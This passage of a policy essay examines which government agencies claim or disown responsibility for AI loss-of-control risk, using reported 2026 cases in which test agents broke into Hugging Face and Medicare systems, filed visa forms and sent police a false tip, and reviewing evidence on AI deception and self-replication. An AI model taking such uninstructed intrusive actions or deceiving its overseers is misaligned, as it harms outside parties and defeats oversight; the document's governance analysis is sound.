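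| CAISSI (US) | "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | Direction from the commerce secretary | None | None in law |
| EU AI Office | "loss of control", in its code of practice | AI Act | Documents, access to models, fines, recalls | Recalls and other corrective measures are optional |
| California Office of Emergency Services | "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | State law of 2025 | Companies must report; the attorney general can sue | Must review companies' reports |
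| New York Department of Financial Services | Similar to California's | State law, in force from January 2027 | Companies must report | Must publish an annual report |

The British institute partly fits the prediction. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and included loss of control among the risks it would study. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, the examples they gave of its work were all forms of misuse: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. But its researchers kept working on loss of control, and in July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the institute has no direct regulatory powers, though it supplies findings to regulators and works with the National Cyber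 Security Centre.

Britain's sector regulators apply the five principles in their own fields, such as online services for Ofcom and workplaces for the Health and Safety Executive. This works fairly well for misuse, because fraud and abusive images already fall within a regulator's remit. A general-purpose system that escaped from its developer's computers might not fall within any regulator's remit until it caused damage.

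The American centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, fits the prediction best. It too began as an AI Safety Institute, under President Biden. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from safety. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change probably means less because, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports, it followed an order telling all executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

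NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's purpose. The centre's staff evaluate AI systems for national security risks under voluntary agreements with developers, and must focus on "demonstrable" risks. The three examples given of these risks are all misuse or closely related to it. The words "such as" before the examples leave room for loss of control, but nobody has added it. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) summarised the centre's focus as the adoption of American AI, competition with China and security.

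In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers often gave it models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Such tests mainly show what a malicious user could get out of a model. In October the centre and two security agencies also published voluntary advice on AI agents that take "uninstructed actions". This is evidence against the prediction, because no law required them to write it.

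The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the weakest example of a regulator disowning these risks. *Article 55* of the EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", which the Act defines broadly enough to cover both misuse and loss of control. A non-binding passage in the Act's preamble mentions "unintended issues of control". Independent experts drafted a code of practice for the Office, and companies can follow it to show that they comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies following the code must always assess loss of control, along with cyber offence, harmful manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

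The EU AI Office has had strong enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and then have independent experts evaluate a model, including its source code (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), named loss of control among the risks that companies must address and added that the rules cover AI "acting outside human control". This public statement suggests that the Office is not trying to avoid the risk.

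The European Commission supervises AI companies, which must prevent the harm themselves. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the Commission "may request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

The Office also shares oversight with national authorities. It alone oversees AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, and national authorities oversee most others. If a small firm's agent runs on another company's model and gets out of control, the Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the agent.

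California is the other exception. Its law makes developers of the most advanced models report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. Loss of control counts as an incident once it has killed or injured someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count before anyone is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York will give developers 72 hours to report incidents, and a new office in its financial regulator will oversee the developers. Illinois has also turned to outside audits.

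The state laws fit the second part of the prediction, since the agencies mostly receive information. But California's legislators named loss of control even though many of the leading developers are based there, so a wish to protect valuable local companies may matter less than assumed in the prediction.

### Who would lead an emergency

An agency can do its own task well and still leave another body to handle the emergency. For example, the California office could receive a report on time but have no power to shut down the model. The table separates five tasks.

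| Task | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving reports | Police and cyber security agencies | EU AI Office and California; New York from 2027; CAISSI and the National Security Agency, voluntarily |
| Testing models | CAISSI and the UK institute | UK institute; the EU AI Office can order tests |
| Setting standards | Criminal, weapons and cyber security law; the EU code | The EU code; voluntary American advice |
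| Enforcing rules | Police, prosecutors and export control officials | EU AI Office; state attorneys general for reporting duties |
| Leading an emergency response | The FBI and CISA for a major American cyberattack | No body specifically assigned |

Some body is responsible for each task in dealing with AI misuse, but none is responsible for leading an emergency response to loss of control. Leading that response would also bring the responsible body more blame than any other task.

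*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), concluded that loss of control was increasingly plausible and remained unaddressed. Governments and companies had no shared way of analysing it and did not agree on which warning signs mattered. Developers did most of the monitoring themselves, with little independent checking, and a model might behave differently in testing than in use.

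Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Ordinary cyber defences might not contain a system that had already gained control of significant resources. They recommended a shared definition, regular exercises and containment measures that developers could use quickly, and suggested that governments consider mandatory reporting. They addressed their main recommendations to "governments", "government stakeholders" and "relevant government departments" without naming a body to take charge, so any one department could agree with all of them and wait for another to act.

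The United States has a plan for major cyberattacks. The draft update by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) divides the work into four "lines of effort". A 2016 presidential directive gives two of the main ones to different agencies. The FBI leads the "threat response", which includes finding and stopping the attacker, and CISA's parent department leads the "asset response", which helps victims repair their systems. If an AI system escaped and broke into hospitals, CISA could help the hospitals much as usual. But the FBI would be investigating the product of a company that might be cooperating fully, and it has no special power to judge whether that company's next training run is safe.

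Later work has extended this kind of plan to AI. According to slides by Raunak and Cihon (2026), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked NIST to include AI in standards and technical tools for incident response teams. It did not ask NIST to lead those teams. NIST later held a workshop with more than 400 participants, some of whom warned that AI agents could fail faster than people could react. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering new guidance with a "Part A" on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a "Part B" on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. This order fits the prediction, but it was also natural for NIST to begin with cybersecurity because it was updating a cybersecurity manual.

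California's law presents the same difficulty. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to work out which authority is "appropriate" and tell it. That authority may be a police or public safety agency.

General emergency services would still deal with the damage. Firefighters don't need to know whether a person or an AI system caused a blackout, and a president or prime minister could put somebody in charge within hours. But nobody has been assigned the decision about the AI system itself, such as whether to cut off a data centre that hospitals depend on. A person who learns only during the emergency that the decision is theirs will have had no chance to practise making it.

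### Other explanations for the mandates

The law explains some of what these bodies can do, but not which risks they choose to name. Nobody in the American government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to heed the centre, as Transformer points out, so it cannot order a developer to stop training a model. But no statute made the commerce secretary choose cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the centre's examples. He could have added loss of control without giving the centre any new power. In Europe and California, lawmakers wrote broad or explicit rules and officials accepted the work, which suggests that a clear legal task can outweigh the incentives to avoid it.

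Lack of expertise is an even weaker explanation. The American centre's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, so the centre employs a leading specialist in the risk its mandate omits. The EU named loss of control without first building a large staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of its evaluation unit, and Christoph cites a recommendation that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

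Money limits how much each body can do. The American centre gets $10 million a year and has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its budget is about an eighth of the British institute's by the Associated Press's figures, or a little over a sixth by Transformer's. An official with so little money might well choose the risks that are easiest to test, even if nobody would blame her for neglecting the others.

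The administration's dislike of regulation explains the American centre's weakness better than fear of blame does. The White House removed the centre's new director after four days in April 2026, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. In September, President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing". But a dislike of regulation should weaken work on misuse as much as work on loss of control. In some ways it has, since the unpublished assessments also cover misuse.

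The administration's interest in national security helps explain why the list of examples contains only misuse. Foreign governments and terrorists can use cyberattacks and chemical weapons, so these risks fit a policy of competing with China. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needed secrecy. This explanation and blame avoidance predict nearly the same mandate, but they would differ over a dangerous loss of control at a Chinese company. An administration concerned with national security should want its centre to study such an incident, whereas officials avoiding blame would have less to gain by staying away from it, since Americans would blame China.

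### How strong the evidence is

The centre's focus on "demonstrable" risks may simply be sensible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) examined how well experiments support the claim that AI systems could escape human control and resist correction. It covered 19 studies of eight properties that could make this possible, including strategic deception, self-preservation and self-replication.

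Three researchers rated each study separately and settled differences by majority vote. They asked whether the experiment measured the property it claimed to measure. For example, a model that seems to deceive its developers might only be repeating a pattern from its training data. They also asked whether the experiment covered the whole property and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

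Overall, loss of control was judged "weakly plausible". No study met the standard for a stronger finding that a property was present, and none scored highly on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Strategic deception had the most assessments, with seven, but was still judged only weakly plausible. The evidence leaned against situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself. The two studies of self-copying disagreed.

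Uuk and colleagues use their labels to describe the quality and direction of the evidence. They decline to give a probability of loss of control, and do not mean that it is unlikely. Weak ratings came mostly from flaws in the experiments, not from experiments that tested for dangerous behaviour and found none. The sample may even overstate the case for concern, because it favoured influential studies, and striking results attract more attention than null ones.

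The finding gives a regulator with 36 staff some reason to spend most of their time on other work. Uuk and colleagues advise such bodies not to take resources from risks with stronger evidence. But they say weak evidence does not justify doing nothing, since loss of control could be irreversible. They add that research on persuasion and self-copying also helps with misuse, so an agency could do some of this work within a mandate that names only misuse.

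How much the severity of loss of control should count depends on how likely it is, which the studies cannot establish. Suppose a government expects a 1 per cent chance each year of a misuse attack that kills 1,000 people, or 10 expected deaths a year. If loss of control could kill a million people and has a yearly chance of one in 10,000, it accounts for 100 expected deaths a year and deserves more attention than misuse. If its yearly chance is one in a million, it accounts for one expected death a year. These figures are invented, but the evidence is too weak to rule out either probability for loss of control.

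Waiting for better evidence may not settle the matter. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers cannot release a dangerous system to see whether it escapes, so some of the most important experiments will always be somewhat artificial. The danger of chemical weapons is easier to demonstrate because people have made and used them. A mandate limited to demonstrable risks therefore favours covering misuse over loss of control, even if both dangers are equally large, and an official can apply it honestly without thinking about blame.

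In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of the research group SaferAI urges regulators to concentrate on the few companies building the most capable models before a major incident happens. The October paper covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it predates a July 2026 incident in which an AI agent running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soares reports that experts saw the incident as both a loss of control and the use of AI for a cyberattack, so an agency in charge only of misuse could have accepted or denied responsibility for it.

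## How agencies responded when AI agents broke into real systems in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI called this "the most severe activity of this kind that we have identified", according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Anthropic then said its models had hacked three other organisations during tests, and Meta and Google made similar disclosures. An OpenAI agent also breached the Australian government's Medicare portal. Between May and August, Anthropic agents that were supposed to fill in a practice form filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. The department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems. An executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 cases that the four companies disclosed between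 July and October, about half of which reached an outside party (TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*).

Anthropic could presumably stop an agent from filing visa forms once it noticed, so some of these cases were not full loss of control. But if the companies' accounts are right, nobody had told the agents to break into anything, so agencies had no criminal to pursue. The cases therefore test the prediction that agencies will accept responsibility for misuse, but will avoid responsibility for loss of control or take on only light tasks, such as collecting reports.

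### The FBI and the Justice Department

FBI director Kash Patel called the break-ins "the new frontier" at a congressional hearing in early autumn. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* reports his answer to Senator Josh Hawley, who had opened his own investigation. Patel suggested that the FBI would go after people who created such models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act", but said it could not punish someone who lawfully built a model that a criminal then altered.

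Both of Patel's examples involve a criminal, and neither covers the subject of Hawley's investigation, a company whose unaltered agent breaks into another company during a test. The FBI had not announced any investigation of the break-ins at that point. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI, but "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law, we'll investigate that".

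Patel described this as a choice about resources and did not claim that the FBI lacked jurisdiction. Courts seldom review such refusals (*Heckler v. Chaney*), and a later director can drop the policy without explanation. The policy is still a disclaimer in practice, because a company that had an accident would take it to mean that the FBI was not looking for it.

Patel has a fairly good legal excuse. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorisation. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company that made it. But Michael Zweiback, who once led a federal cybercrime unit in Los Angeles, thought the department had laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. The law probably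 makes a conviction difficult, but it doesn't prevent an investigation.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced a bill on 1 October that would make both the builders and the users of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. An FBI director who wanted to deal with accidents but lacked the legal power could ask Congress to pass the bill.

The Justice Department set up a task force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to the National Law Review, it is meant to protect American technology against "the misuse of SI by foreign state and state-sponsored actors", international criminal organisations, and people or companies that break the law. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's name for AI.) The memorandum lists six tasks, including coordinating investigations, recommending enforcement priorities and writing guidance for prosecutors,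 but none of them mentions agents that act without instructions.

Officials wrote the memorandum three months after OpenAI's disclosure, so they almost certainly knew about the problem. The memorandum's wording closely fits the prediction. However, prosecutors deal with unlawful conduct every day, and a task force of prosecutors would probably have focused on misuse even if nobody could be blamed for an escaped agent. The memorandum also mentions companies engaged in "other unlawful conduct", which could allow a case about reckless testing.

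### The Federal Trade Commission

By contrast, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told a conference in Austin in late September that he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Townhall (2026) quotes him as saying, "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct." He said that in many of the cases, records of the agents' actions showed that people had instructed them to take those actions.

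On 30 September a spokesperson confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. The commission had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The investigation was the first formal American enforcement step over rogue agents, according to World Journal's *聯邦首度執法 劍指失控AI代理*, which relays a Reuters report. Officials planned to demand information and compel testimony from developers and METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

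This is the clearest claim of responsibility by any of the American agencies, and it counts against the prediction. Nobody had ordered the FTC to take on escaped agents, and the companies it chose to investigate are among the most valuable in the country. Maor's theory of reputation better predicts what the FTC did, since he expected regulators to announce their authority when news emerged about how serious a harm could be. But his theory doesn't fully explain it either, because Ferguson's concern about the companies predated the Hugging Face attack.

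Ferguson had taken a narrower view of the FTC's powers as a commissioner in 2024, before he became chairman. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, recalls that Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Ferguson argued that punishing a developer because other people might use its tool to deceive would stretch the agency's authority. The statute has not changed since, so it might look as though he changed his reading of it after a scandal.

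The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Rytr's customers would have written the fake reviews, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own agents when the break-ins happened. In Ferguson's terms, both companies made the hammer and swung it. If a customer's agent breaks into a hospital next year, his principle might lead the FTC to pursue the customer rather than the developer. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest developers now has contract terms that make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The FTC's claim could therefore cover laboratory accidents but few of those that happen after companies sell the agents.

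Ferguson's theory also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is why a model would break into a system when its developer never asked it to. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". People had set those tasks, which is consistent with what Ferguson said. Treating the agent as a tool like a hammer settles who should pay, but the developer also needs to know the cause, and the theory doesn't help anyone find it.

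### Britain, Australia and California

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had said by early August that it was aware of the hacking incidents and was "monitoring developments closely". The regulator already had regular contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ITPro's *Reports*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would look at regulation if it seemed likely to help keep the public safe.

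The data regulator's statement that it was monitoring is closest to deferral, though it did not name another body that should act first. The regulator committed to nothing and could still step in later. It made the statement within weeks of the first disclosures, when it may have been too early to know whether anyone's personal data was involved. A data regulator has little reason to investigate a break-in that exposed no personal data, so this response is weak evidence for the prediction.

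In Australia, the obstacle was late notice. According to TechRadar, OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. Unless officials had learned of the breach some other way, they could not have accepted or denied responsibility for it before then. Like Britain, Australia relied on voluntary cooperation with developers through an AI safety institute.

American local authorities had the same trouble. In July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, which the company did not detect for 72 days. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that police criticised the delay. A reporting deadline wouldn't have helped much, because the company didn't know until then that it had anything to report.

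State attorneys general can act only under their own states' laws. California's law covers loss of control only when it causes death or injury, so the visa applications would not qualify.

### The White House Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). According to the Hindustan Times, the reported charter names Ferguson, Pentagon research and engineering head Emil Michael, and government personnel head Scott Kupor as vice chairs. Clayton and the three vice chairs all already have demanding jobs.

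The Force has 120 days to write a report for the president, due in February 2027. The report will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of too much regulation. Under its charter, the Force is also to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards.

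Of all American officials, Clayton has sounded the most willing to take responsibility for the risk. He told a television interviewer on 17 October that "the American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026). He said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations its agents had affected and to prevent a repeat. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) also quotes the Force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

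But he meant mostly the companies' responsibility. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI that hacks websites. The rule is reasonable because the developer is usually best placed to stop its own agent. But the public also learns from it in advance whom to blame, and if a government repeats it often enough, few people may ask why nobody had inspected the developer.

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force put Michael in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report incidents. At its meeting on 12 November, he described progress on national reporting standards, and members discussed how to get more organisations to report. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report, says they considered letting providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, report attacks without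 fear of legal consequences. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays a different account from Bloomberg, in which officials asked agencies to limit AI companies' liability for 12 months so that the companies would report serious incidents.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the Force softened its position within a month of threatening the companies. There is a good argument for softening it because, as Hoefer points out, an honest report tells the government what failed and when engineers knew, which a prosecutor or someone suing the company would also want to know. One of the Force's vice chairs is also investigating the companies, which makes the problem worse, since a developer might reasonably wonder whether a report to Michael would end up with Ferguson.

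CISA, which helps victims of major cyberattacks, has no visible place on the Force. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) pointed this out on 5 October. Four weeks later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) described the agency as "conspicuously missing" and reported that experts worried the Force would struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it.

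The White House chose the members, so CISA's absence is poor evidence that the agency avoided involvement. The reported charter also directs the Force to work with CISA's parent department, and the national cyber director attended the November meeting. But when agents next break into a hospital's computers, the officials with the most authority over AI will have to coordinate with an agency that was not included.

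The Force has no obvious power to give companies orders. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that it lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress. The White House pandemic office had the backing of Congress and still stood empty for a year, so a body that exists only because a president wants it could disappear even more easily.

### The October guidance

On 16 October, the day after the Force's first meeting, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published joint advice for companies that train or test AI agents. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits their operator has set on the task or on human oversight. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed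 the agent to take it.

This definition separates control incidents from misuse more clearly than any earlier American document about these agencies' work. It is broader than loss of control, because it includes events in which the operator can regain control within seconds. Hoefer notes that an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, and he thinks the visa applications look like a control incident.

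The definition is hard to reconcile with what Ferguson said in Austin. If people had instructed the agents to do what they did, most of the 2026 cases would not be control incidents. The companies have a reason to call an action uninstructed, since that sounds less blameworthy, and an enforcement agency has a reason to say that someone instructed it. The government has not appointed anyone to decide which description is right in a given case.

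The advice is voluntary. A company should first make any report the law requires to CISA and the police, and may then send details of the incident to NIST's AI centre and the NSA (National Law Review). One break-in could produce reports to four bodies, and the advice does not require any of them to act. Buzbee's worry about scattered demands applies to these reports as well as to residents' letters, because each body may assume another is dealing with the case.

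NIST held its workshop on AI incidents in May, before the break-in at Hugging Face became public. The break-ins therefore did not start the work on the advice, though they may have sped it up or changed its emphasis.

### Punishment, reporting and prevention

The table shows a score for each agency's response and the work the agency took on. The scores are judgements, and the British entry describes the situation in early August.

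| Body | Score | Punishment | Reporting | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Disclaimer for accidents | Only for intended crimes | None announced | None announced |
| Justice Department task force | Claim over misuse | Coordinates prosecutions | None announced | Of misuse only |
| FTC | Claim | Possible, after its investigation | Can demand information | None announced |
| UK data regulator | Closest to deferral | None announced | Informal contact with developers | None announced |
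| Super Intelligence Force | Claim to coordinate, then procedure | Threatened, then perhaps softened | Designing the system | Agreed dates for companies' own controls |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Procedure | None | Receive voluntary reports | Voluntary advice |

The kind of work agencies accepted largely fits the prediction. Most took on reporting or punishment, which happen after an agent has escaped, and none accepted a duty to prevent the next escape.

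The blame-avoidance theory predicts less accurately whether agencies would get involved. Within about three months of OpenAI's disclosure, the FTC had confirmed an investigation, the president had created a coordinating body and three agencies had defined the problem in writing. An official determined to avoid blame could have said much less. By comparison, Congress took 31 years to legislate on solar storms after the Quebec blackout.

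One explanation is that the risk was no longer rare. Some 30 cases had been disclosed in four months, so no official could plausibly call another one unlikely. In the harbour illustration, raising the annual chance of a fire from 1 to 10 per cent cut the blame needed to change the director's mind by more than two-thirds.

The break-ins may also differ from the risk that agencies have most reason to disown. Suppose the battery barge had small fires every week. The director could earn some credit for putting them out, and the town would blame her if she did nothing. She might still say very little about a fire that could burn the whole barge and send smoke over 80,000 people. The 2026 incidents were mostly like the small fires, so we can't tell from agencies' willingness to deal with them whether anyone would accept responsibility for an AI system that people could not stop.

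Politics also explains part of the response. The president created the Force about a month before the midterm elections, and NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the White House meeting that preceded it as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. A president cannot tell voters that AI is outside his mandate. Trump gave Clayton and Michael the work, whereas the FTC volunteered. Their appointments show that someone with authority can quickly assign responsibility for a risk, which is consistent with the volunteer's dilemma.

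Prevention has stayed mainly with the companies. Members of the Force met the signatories of the voluntary White House accord on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They are also to announce by that date how they will monitor models "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They promised minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

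These steps could prevent some break-ins, and the companies know their own systems better than any inspector would. The steps also let officials say, if a break-in happens anyway, that the company broke a promise the government had no legal power to enforce.

The administration is also relying on the threat of lawsuits to make companies careful. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules and that some experts doubt whether American law covers rogue agents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told lawmakers that he opposes exempting AI companies from liability. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the policy to cause disputes over who pays.

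Liability can prevent harm when a company expects to pay for all of it. This works for a break-in whose damage the company can afford, but not for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion because it can't lose more than it has. Fear of lawsuits would therefore justify spending at most $1 billion on removing the danger, while the public would want it to spend up to $10 billion. An agency could address this gap by requiring tests and containment before a company runs its agents, but none of the American bodies had taken on that task by early December.

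## Rules and institutions that force a named owner

A legislature that wants somebody to prevent a fire on the battery barge can make the director of the Harbour Safety Office responsible for it, or make it harder for her to defend a refusal. In the earlier calculation, she declined because owning the risk took effort and brought extra blame. A rule can change her choice by paying for the effort, by raising the blame for staying out, or by making prevention visible enough to earn credit. Most of the designs below raise the blame for staying out, which costs a government very little.

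### Registers that name a lead department

The British government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023) lists who leads on each type of emergency. Most of its 46 entries name a lead for assessing the risk, for preparing and responding, and for recovery. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, chooses the lead, usually the department that already handles that area of policy. If an emergency has no clear lead, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on whom to appoint and, if necessary, leads the response itself until a lead is appointed.

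The list assigns some of the work that American auditors found nobody was doing. In England, the Health and Safety Executive leads on preventing dangerous pathogens from escaping from workplaces, and the health department leads the response if one does. Responsibility for solar storms is more divided. The Met Office assesses the risk, and three departments share the response according to whether the storm damages satellites, flights or the electricity grid.

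A published list of who is responsible for each risk exposes an agency to more blame if it fails to act, because a journalist can look up who was supposed to be in charge. But the list doesn't fund any of the work. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wanted the national risk register to go further and assign each risk to a department or team, with actions and deadlines.

Before COVID-19, Britain's health department was the named owner for pandemics, and the worst case the government planned for was influenza. *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office* (Markson, 2025) reports that the UK's COVID-19 inquiry called for the government to abolish the lead-department model for whole-system emergencies. The government kept the model but gave the Cabinet Office a larger role. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office,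 2026) describes a programme, piloted in December 2025, in which independent panels will examine plans for the worst crises. Such outside checks address a weakness of naming a lead department, since the named department can still prepare for the wrong disaster.

None of the 46 entries is about AI. If terrorists used AI to plan a chemical attack, the Home Office would usually lead, because it already leads on malicious releases of chemicals. If an AI system escaped and disrupted hospitals and banks, the health department would lead on the hospitals and the Treasury on the banks, but no department would clearly lead on the AI system, so the Cabinet Office would probably have to step in. That default is useful, but an official who might get the job only during the emergency has little reason to prepare for it. The government also left a few risks off the list for national security reasons, so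 it may have chosen an owner in secret.

More recent documents suggest why the gap has lasted. The government separates acute risks, which are sudden events such as floods, from chronic ones, which do their damage over years. Each acute risk in the national assessment has a lead department. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) classes AI as chronic, alongside climate change, and asks the owners of acute risks to show how AI affects theirs. The register contains 95 acute risks, so responsibility for thinking about AI is spread among all their owners, much as Buzbee would have feared.

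The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025) discusses AI at more length. Its lists of vulnerabilities and possible futures cover biased data, lost jobs, disinformation and attacks by less skilled people, but not loss of control. Treating AI as a chronic risk makes sense for jobs, which may disappear over decades, but an AI system escaping from its developer's computers would be an acute event.

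Listing AI as a potential emergency would only be a start. China did so in February 2025, when its national emergency plan included AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that China's measures to prevent such emergencies during a model's development are still underdeveloped.

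A government can also abolish the department it named. The British list made the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology responsible for telecommunications failures, but the government abolished that department in July 2026. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* (2026) reports that two other departments took over parts of its work and that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, moved to the Cabinet Office. The Institute for Government, which studies how Whitehall works, expected the change to cause uncertainty and a loss of focus. The change may help in AI emergencies, because the minister now works in the department that takes charge when no other department does.

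### One body for everything left over

A list of hazards can't include one that its writers haven't thought of. Some laws deal with this by making one body responsible for whatever other laws don't cover. If the Harbour Safety Office's statute also covered "any other serious hazard in a port", its director could hardly disclaim responsibility for a battery by saying that it isn't cargo.

The European Union makes companies responsible for consumer product risks that its more specific safety rules leave uncovered. Its General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires companies to sell only safe products, and national authorities can order them to withdraw dangerous goods from sale.

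An earlier version of the law shows how such a rule can help. In 2008 and 2009, people in several European countries developed painful rashes and burns from new sofas and shoes. The cause was dimethylfumarate, a chemical that manufacturers put in sachets to prevent mould. EU manufacturers could not legally use it for this purpose, but no rule stopped companies from importing furniture that already contained it. The European Commission used the general safety law to order a ban within months, and a permanent ban under chemicals law followed in 2012.

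Under the current regulation, companies must consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities", so it could cover an AI-powered toy. It would not cover an AI agent that escapes during a laboratory test, because nobody has sold that agent to a consumer.

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces a similar rule. The general duty clause of a 1970 law requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA must show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it.

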